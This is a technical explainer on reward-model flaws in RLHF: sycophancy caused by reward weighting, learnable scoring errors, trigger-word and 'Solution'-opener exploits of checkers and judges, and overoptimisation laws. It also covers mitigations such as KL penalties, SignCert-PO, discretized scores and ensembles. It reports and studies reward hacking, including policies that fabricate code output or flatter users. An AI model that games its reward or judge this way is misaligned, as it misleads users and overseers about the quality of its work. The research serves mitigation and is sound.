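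Changing the weights on reward signals can make a flattering reply beat an honest one, even if the scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply wins 7.2 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins 7.2 to 6.4.

Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began the full rollback on 28 April.

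OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It does not report that rewording a response changed its reward, so the episode has not been shown to be a case of brittleness.

### Random errors and learnable errors

A brittle reward model can change its scores in response to incidental wording. If these changes follow no pattern, they add noise to training, and their effects partly cancel over many updates. But if the same wording keeps raising the score, the policy can learn to use it.

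A scoring error that looks erratic on individual prompts can still teach the policy a consistent habit. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points for a list on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 points on the other half. If the policy can't distinguish these prompts, the errors cancel out and training doesn't favor lists overall. But if the reward model adds points on 60% of the prompts and subtracts them on 40%, lists gain 0.4 points on average. About 100 comparisons would be enough to distinguish that average from zero, and a training run contains far more.

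Most experiments on noisy rewards use answers that are either right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes random errors by two rates, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one by an average of

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If both rates are 20 per cent, J is 0.6, and the theory predicts learning at about 60 per cent of the normal speed. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and when J is negative the reward favours wrong answers.

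Some policies tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, although J was still positive. In another study, reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Noise only partly averages out, and the remaining harm depends on the policy and the training set-up.

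Errors that a policy can learn to exploit can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of its answers and otherwise kept doing the arithmetic. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker.

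When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent because the policy learned to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The damage therefore depended on what else changed when the policy used the trigger. The checker's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly, since a checker that rarely made mistakes at the start could still cause a complete collapse.

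A loophole that works inconsistently is harder to learn. Suppose a policy gets 60 per cent of its answers right, and switching to a trigger makes all of them wrong. If the checker always accepts the trigger, switching raises the average reward from 0.6 to 1. If the checker accepts it only half the time, the reward falls to 0.5, and training discourages the switch. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that their policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

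Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. One run without trouble therefore doesn't show that the reward model is free of loopholes.

A reward model's errors are less random than the artificial ones in these experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, drew new errors each time a prompt came up again, whereas a typical reward model gives the same text the same score every time. In principle, the exact solution to the RLHF objective would favour every overrated text, however arbitrary the error. But a policy rarely writes the same long response twice, so it learns mainly from errors that many responses share. A stock opening that fits almost any answer could therefore spread quickly if the reward model overrates it, while an accidental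 bonus for an unusual sentence hardly matters.

Scoring errors can also do harm without a trigger if they match what the policy already tends to do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. The policy earned 149 per cent more reward than it did with correct references, because it easily reproduced those mistakes, but its accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 9.8 points across five mathematics benchmarks when all the references were wrong.

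### Evidence on brittleness itself

None of these training experiments isolates the effect of brittleness. To do that, researchers would need to train the same policy separately against two reward models that are equally accurate on ordinary responses but differ in stability under paraphrase, then compare the quality of the results. No published study appears to have done this. reWordBench did not test policy-gradient training, and Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to search for overrated responses, looks for scoring errors of any kind.

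In the closest case, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) trained a policy using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which rewarded each response it classified as matching a reference answer. The run collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and consisting of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting as correct.

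The judge's verdict also depended on how such an empty response was worded. On a set of questions from many subjects, it accepted "Solution" 69 per cent of the time but the Spanish word "Respuesta" only 31 per cent. Neither contains an answer, so the difference in wording should not have affected the verdict. Training appears to have found some of the wordings that the judge accepted most often.

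The collapse doesn't prove that instability caused it, since a judge that accepted every empty opener equally often would be more stable and just as easy to exploit. This judge was also a general language model with a reference answer to check against, not a reward model trained on human preferences.

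## Limiting exploitation during reinforcement learning

Developers can reduce the damage from a flawed reward model by changing the training run instead of the reward model. The simplest method is to keep the policy close to the reference policy. To use it well, developers need to know roughly how far the policy can move before true quality stops rising.

### How much optimisation a reward model can bear

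In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

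The gold score rose and then fell, both in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning with PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and measure the gain from the reference policy's average gold score. The curves then fit

best-of-n: gain = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − γ log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and γ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. (The original paper writes β for γ, but here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small movements.

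In reinforcement learning, quality peaks where the derivative, α − γ log d − γ, is zero. This occurs at d = e^(α/γ − 1), where the gain is γd. For illustration, if α is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, with quality in standard deviations of the gold score, the peak is at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, or a KL divergence of 20 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
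| 9 | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.42 |

On this curve, stopping too early loses little of the gain. A run that stops at 9 nats gives up 6 per cent of the best possible gain, while one that continues to 100 nats gives up more than half. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the formula, the gain returns to zero when d reaches e times its value at the peak, whatever the coefficients. A run without a penalty whose quality peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

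A larger reward model tolerates more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, but γ fell smoothly as size increased. In the example, lowering γ only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.175, doubles the divergence at which the gain peaks to 41 nats and raises the peak gain from 0.90 to 1.12.

Policy size mattered less. In a comparison of only two sizes, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

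Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence from the reference policy, but did not change the gold score. The penalty kept the final policy closer to the reference policy, much as stopping earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend strongly on the training settings. A penalty is still convenient because it removes the need to choose a stopping point, although its coefficient, β, has to be chosen instead.

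These results measure agreement with another reward model, the gold model. If the gold model shares a bias with the proxy, exploiting that bias looks like a real improvement, so true quality may peak earlier than the gold score does.

### How preference data limits the useful KL budget

More preference data also helped in those experiments, once the reward model had at least about 2,000 comparisons to train on. Below that number, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The experiments yielded no clean formula for the effect of data.

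Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

This result follows from a simple model of selection. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks among relevant responses independently of their rewards. A policy that stays within K nats of it can then gain at most σ√(2K).

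The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that knew the exact rewards of all of these could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N Gaussian draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Doubling M adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the second limit. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the budget is 7.6 nats and the gain is at most 3.90σ. With 200,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.3 nats and the largest gain is 4.07σ, about 4 per cent more. Doubling the 3.90σ gain would take about 800 trillion comparisons. Under this model, a developer who doubles the preference data should let the policy move less than one nat further.

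Doubling M may add even less than 0.69 nats. To show that a policy can get close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues construct one that learns the full ranking of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. With that design, doubling M adds only 0.35 nats.

The model treats responses as unrelated, so learning that one clear explanation is good provides no information about any other. A real reward model generalises from features that responses share, which lets it score new text but also gives it its biases. The probability p only crudely represents this generalisation, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The formula can therefore suggest how much to change a budget, but not what the budget should be.

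The proof also assumes a reward model that draws the best possible inference from the comparisons. Its scores are right on average for whatever response the policy picks, so extra optimisation eventually stops improving quality but doesn't reduce it. The decline in real experiments comes from faults that the proof leaves out, such as brittleness. A flawed reward model could start to mislead the policy well before the budget reaches log M.

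A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, M, the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M.

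The evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Adding realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, lowered the fit to around 95 or 96 per cent. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

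These tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates the exact solution to the RLHF objective, rather than training a policy. Actual training can need a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. In the summarisation experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), true quality peaked at a divergence of about 100. Log M was below 15 even for the largest dataset, which had 2.3 million comparisons, so setting K to log M would have stopped training far too soon.

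### When a KL penalty guarantees nothing

The fitted curves describe only the reward models that the researchers tested. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general limit on KL penalties. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not much rarer than large ones, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

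Such a policy gives responses that score above some high threshold t a total probability of 10/t and keeps the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. This raises the average score by about 10 or more. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how rare the high-scoring responses were under the reference policy.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL cost if the old share was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if the old share was e^(−t) (light tail) |
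|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. The policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy 99.99 per cent of the time, so its average true quality is almost unchanged unless true quality can also take enormous values. Yet its average score is higher by at least 10, and no ordinary penalty would discourage this policy.

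A fixed limit on KL divergence may not help either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits use more of the allowed divergence, so the policy must either exploit less often or lower the quality of its normal responses. Once the average score is already high, lowering quality reduces the score less than exploiting less often does. They think true quality then probably ends up near its starting level, but they don't prove it.

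The argument fails if scores have an upper limit or a light tail. If no score can exceed 20, the policy has to produce top-scoring responses often to raise its average by 10, and the KL penalty discourages that. Any model with a limited text length has a highest score, so in practice the argument holds only if extreme scores are large enough to matter. Capping the score is an easy precaution, but it discards information when some responses really are exceptionally good.

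The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the policy has sampled, and the policy will never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Training would have to reach that response through a series of more common ones, each with a higher score than the last.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly Gaussian, as were the Pythia-based model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored only 1.9 points above the average for Llama's own text, and it was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama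 while raising the average score by about 0.02.

These results suggest that the catastrophic case is unlikely for those two models. But 16,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A brittle reward model that gave one accidental phrase a huge score could easily pass both checks.

Light tails don't guarantee success either. If errors are Gaussian and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed errors, but with the exponential tail in the table, the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less, so the result can be relied on only for thinner tails. Independence is also unrealistic. The earlier best-of-n examples included Gaussian errors that were larger for bad responses, and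 quality still collapsed. Kwa and colleagues suspect a similar dependence caused the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Stopping on held-out quality

Since neither a formula nor a KL penalty shows in advance where quality will peak, developers have to measure quality during the run. They can save the policy at regular intervals, have each saved version answer the same held-out prompts, and ask people or a trusted judge to compare the answers with the reference policy's. As with choosing n, the reward model being optimised can't serve as the judge.

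With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints may be chance. Waiting for a second or third low reading usually does little harm because the win-rate curve is flat near its peak. The developer should then confirm the chosen checkpoint's win rate on other prompts, as when choosing a cap on n.

A second warning sign is a fall in the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of new responses from the current policy. In the summarisation runs by Ono and colleagues, this accuracy fell towards 50 per cent as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point. A reward model at 50 per cent adds only noise and bias, even if it still scores well on its original test set.

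Early stopping can only recover the best policy reached during the run. In the same experiments, a modified training method produced a better policy than early stopping could recover.

### Discounting fragile updates

The modified method, SignCert-PO, changes how much each response contributes to an update. An error that flips the sign of a response's advantage pushes the policy in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example of the bulleted list. Ono and colleagues try to identify advantages whose sign would flip if the reward model were slightly different.

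The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal features, h, by a list of weights, w, to produce the score. The advantage of a response is therefore w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the features over the group of responses to the same prompt. The smallest change in the weights that would bring an advantage A to zero has the length

margin = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A response has a small margin if its score is close to the group's average or its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/margin, which reduces the advantage's size by ε‖h − h̄‖.

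| Advantage | Distance of features from the group average | Margin | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| +0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

The method reverses the update whenever the margin is smaller than ε. It sets ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the responses (40 per cent in one set of tests) have margins below it. Reversing an unreliable update is harder to justify than shrinking it, because doubt about whether a response is better than average is not evidence that it is worse.

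The researchers tested the method against a Dr. GRPO baseline on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A gold model compared each policy's responses with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best of three other methods | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
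| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO improved results most where ordinary training worked worst. On the instruction data, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training, and SignCert-PO prevented this. With the larger Qwen policy, the differences between SignCert-PO and the next-best method were within the variation between runs, and on one summarisation task SignCert-PO was no better than Dr. GRPO. SignCert-PO helped most when the proxy was trained on little preference data. It added almost nothing to the running time.

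It does not replace the KL penalty. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 on the summaries made true quality collapse with both methods.

The gold models are a reason for caution. The gold model for the smaller policies was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which proved sensitive to answer formats in reWordBench. The researchers also chose every method's settings by the win rate measured by the gold model, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

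SignCert-PO changes the reward model's weights rather than the wording of the response, so it doesn't directly test for brittleness. In the closest check, researchers added random noise to the numerical representation of the input text, and advantages with larger margins kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.67). Nobody has shown that the margin predicts which rankings stay the same when responses are paraphrased.

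### Coarser scores

Another approach is to remove small score differences before they reach the policy. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good responses. For example, a policy asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 could correctly answer Novak Djokovic or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. One Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win a title there that year.

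The method scores each response four more times, using dropout to switch off a random 2 per cent of the network's units each time, and measures how much the scores vary. It then estimates the probability that two responses' scores lie within a set tolerance of each other, such as 10 points. It puts responses in the same group if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Finally, it replaces each score with the rank of its group, so a set of eight responses might receive only the scores 1, 2 and 3.

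If grouping gives all the responses to a prompt the same score, the update is zero, so GRPO has no trivial differences to magnify. Grouping doesn't remove undeserved differences larger than the tolerance, and it can turn a trivial difference into a full step when two nearly equal scores fall into neighbouring groups.

The dropout measurements may contribute little. To group two responses, the researchers required a probability of 60 or 80 per cent, depending on the reward model, that their scores lie within the tolerance. At those levels, more variation always makes it harder for two responses to share a group. For example, if two responses have the same average score but each varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability that they lie within a tolerance of 10 points is only 52 per cent, so they are not grouped. The method therefore doesn't use coarser groups where the reward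 model is less certain, and the grouping probably depends mostly on the tolerance. Consistent with this, taking more dropout samples did not improve the results.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether grouping scores into coarser ones limits exploitation, using preference data with a planted flaw. Most pairs favoured answers that followed instructions, but 10 or 20 per cent favoured answers with hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the original scores got better at following instructions, then worse. With 20 per cent flawed pairs, one answer to a riddle ended up with "possibly" in nearly every sentence. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions. The simpler precaution of clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10 per cent flawed pairs but failed badly with 20 per cent.

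They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four released reward models at two KL penalty strengths, running each combination three times. The table gives average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, first with original scores and then with grouped scores. Before training, the policy's accuracy was 47.2 per cent.

| Reward model | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6% | 51.9 → 52.6% |
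| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8% | 51.6 → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9% | 48.5 → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0% | 20.8 → 45.1% |

Across this and two other tests, accuracy improved by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. The researchers report no significant losses in the other 14, but these include the fall from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent, where one of the three runs collapsed and the results varied too widely to be conclusive. Even with the three largest gains on MATH, the policy was less accurate than before training, so grouping reduced the damage but did not make those reward models useful for mathematics. Grouping also increased training time by about 15 per cent.

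### New preferences between rounds

The methods so far do not update the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Iterated RLHF is meant to keep it up to date. After a limited amount of training, developers collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and continue training the policy.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much this could help. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each new reward model is as good on the current policy's responses as the first one was at the start. The total gain is then

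d(α − γ log d + γ log k)

so splitting the run into k rounds adds γd log k. In the worked example, a single round that goes to d = 10 ends with a gain of 0.39, far past its peak. Two rounds of d = 5 each would end with 1.78, because each stops close to the peak of its own curve.

This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit, and the underlying formula already fails at small distances. The assumption that every reward model is equally good may also fail, because new comparisons can't correct the reward model's overrating of a phrase that the policy already uses in every response. Developers can reduce this risk by including in the comparisons some responses from the reference policy, or versions of the new responses with the phrase removed.

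The limit of 0.69 nats per doubling of the data may not apply to iterated RLHF. Aouad and colleagues assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the responses' true rewards, but later rounds, by design, compare responses from an already improved policy. Spreading 300,000 comparisons over several rounds might therefore support more optimisation than collecting them all at the start. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

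Generating new responses during training isn't enough to limit exploitation without new judgements as well. In the experiment with planted format biases, iterative DPO used the same reward model throughout and still amplified the bias. Training directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which quality under these methods rose and then fell in the same way.

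## Combining several reward models

A developer can score each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine the scores, instead of limiting how hard a policy optimises against one flawed model. If only one member overrates a phrase, the phrase raises the combined score less than it raises that member's score, but combining scores doesn't help if every member overrates it.

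*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine scores that are now standard. The mean is the average of the J scores, and the worst case is the lowest score. The variance penalty is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The table applies each rule to two responses scored by three reward models.

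| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean ranks A higher, while the other two rules rank B higher because they penalise responses on which the members disagree. Which ranking is right depends on why one member gave A a low score. That member may have been the only one whose score wasn't inflated by A's style, or the only one that scored a good argument too low.

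Using the lowest score from any member protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. Using the mean doesn't give this protection, because if one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2.

The developer has to put the scores on a common scale before combining them, because the Bradley-Terry training loss stays the same when a constant is added to all of a member's scores for a prompt. Adding 10 to both scores from the member that scored A at −1 makes the lowest scores 2 for A and 0.8 for B. The worst-case rule then switches to A, although every member still ranks A and B in the same order. A's mean score is still 0.2 higher than B's.

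To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, uses the same term and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula contains all three rules:

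combined score = −β log((1/J) · Σ e^(−rⱼ/β))

Here rⱼ is the score from member j, and β sets how strongly the rule penalizes disagreement among members. The next table applies the formula to response A, with scores of 2, 2 and −1. The last column gives the mean minus variance/(2β).

| β | Combined score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 (the mean) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
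| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −9.00 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 (the worst case) | No lower limit |

The formula gives the lowest total an adversary can reach by shifting weight between the members, where the total is the weighted average score plus a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. At β = 1, the adversary gives 91 per cent of the weight to the member that scored A at −1. This lowers the average to −0.73, and the penalty adds 0.73, for a total of 0.00. A large β keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean, while a β close to zero lets nearly all the weight go to the lowest score.

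The variance penalty is exact if the members' scores follow a Gaussian distribution. For other distributions it is an approximation, and it fails when β is small. At β = 0.1 it gives response A a score of −9, though no member scored it below −1, so no weighted average of the three scores could be that low.

A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. With five members and Gaussian scores, the standard error of the variance is about 71 per cent of the variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, where a single very low score can dominate the result of the exact formula.

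They also suggest using the KL penalty coefficient from RLHF as β, which leaves the developer one fewer setting to tune. This can make the rule extremely cautious. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their main PPO runs, and using that value as β would multiply the variance by 50. In their best-of-n experiments, multiplying it by 0.5 worked best. Hahami and colleagues do allow the two coefficients to differ.

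The mathematics can support either lowering or raising the score when members disagree, depending on the starting assumptions. Hahami and colleagues start from Bayesian assumptions instead of an adversary and derive the same formula with the signs reversed, β log((1/J) · Σ e^(rⱼ/β)), which raises the score. At β = 1, response A would get 1.62. The argument for the cautious version is that optimisation tends to select overrated responses, so disagreement about a high-scoring response is more likely to mean that its score is too high.

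### The founding experiments

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and main proxy models of 44 million. Each ensemble had five members trained on identical data, which differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

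In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. As n grew, the gold score never declined under the worst case or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

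Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether the members of such an ensemble differ enough. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different candidates as the best of the same 16 more than half the time.

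The researchers compared ensembles of five that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that didn't. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, with the largest members and the mean rule, the selected summary beat one from the starting policy at these rates:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

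The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. On the summaries, PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences, also favoured ensembles whose members had different pretraining. On a dialogue task, its judgements showed no significant difference between the two types of ensemble in best-of-n, though both beat a single reward model.

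In reinforcement learning, even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not prevent some faults. On the dialogue task, the share of responses in list format rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble rewarded these changes because all five members did.

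Preferred and rejected responses contained lists about equally often, so the annotators' choices don't explain the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the policy to produce responses very different from those the annotators compared, and that all the reward models extrapolate to these responses in the same wrong way.

### Why the two papers read differently

Coste and colleagues write that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Much of the difference comes from how each paper measured true quality. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to write the labels and judge the results. If it scored lists highly, a policy that wrote more of them would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues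 used human preferences and also checked the outputs for changes in style.

The kinds of error probably differed too. Very small reward models trained on randomly reversed labels are likely to make many errors that vary with the random seed and partly cancel when the models are combined. In contrast, all the ensemble members shared the error patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

This may also explain the conflicting results on the three rules. Coste and colleagues found the mean inferior when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was the best rule or close to it in most cases, and that taking the worst case was generally inferior. But cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Cautious rules seem to help most when the individual reward models are unreliable.

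The PPO results are closer than the headlines suggest. Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to stop the decline.

### Why more members add little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a standard formula from statistics. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The sum of J errors then has variance Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the averaged error:

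σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the members' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/J. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many members the developer adds. An ensemble of J members therefore reduces the variance only as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would.

| Correlation of errors | Five members count as | Fifty members count as | Limit |
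|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.18 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five members reduce the typical error by 18 per cent, and fifty reduce it by 22 per cent. Replacing one of the five with a member that makes different mistakes is likely to help more than adding forty-five more of the same kind.

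Best-of-n still selects for the error that remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if the errors have no heavy tails, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, selecting from 64 candidates with five members gives the same bound as selecting from 17 with one. Under this bound, an ensemble makes a moderately larger n tolerable, but not an unlimited one.

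### What disagreement cannot reveal

The variance penalty relies on disagreement to identify bad scores. To see when this works, divide each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part uⱼ that is its own, and suppose these parts are independent. Then

variance of the averaged error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

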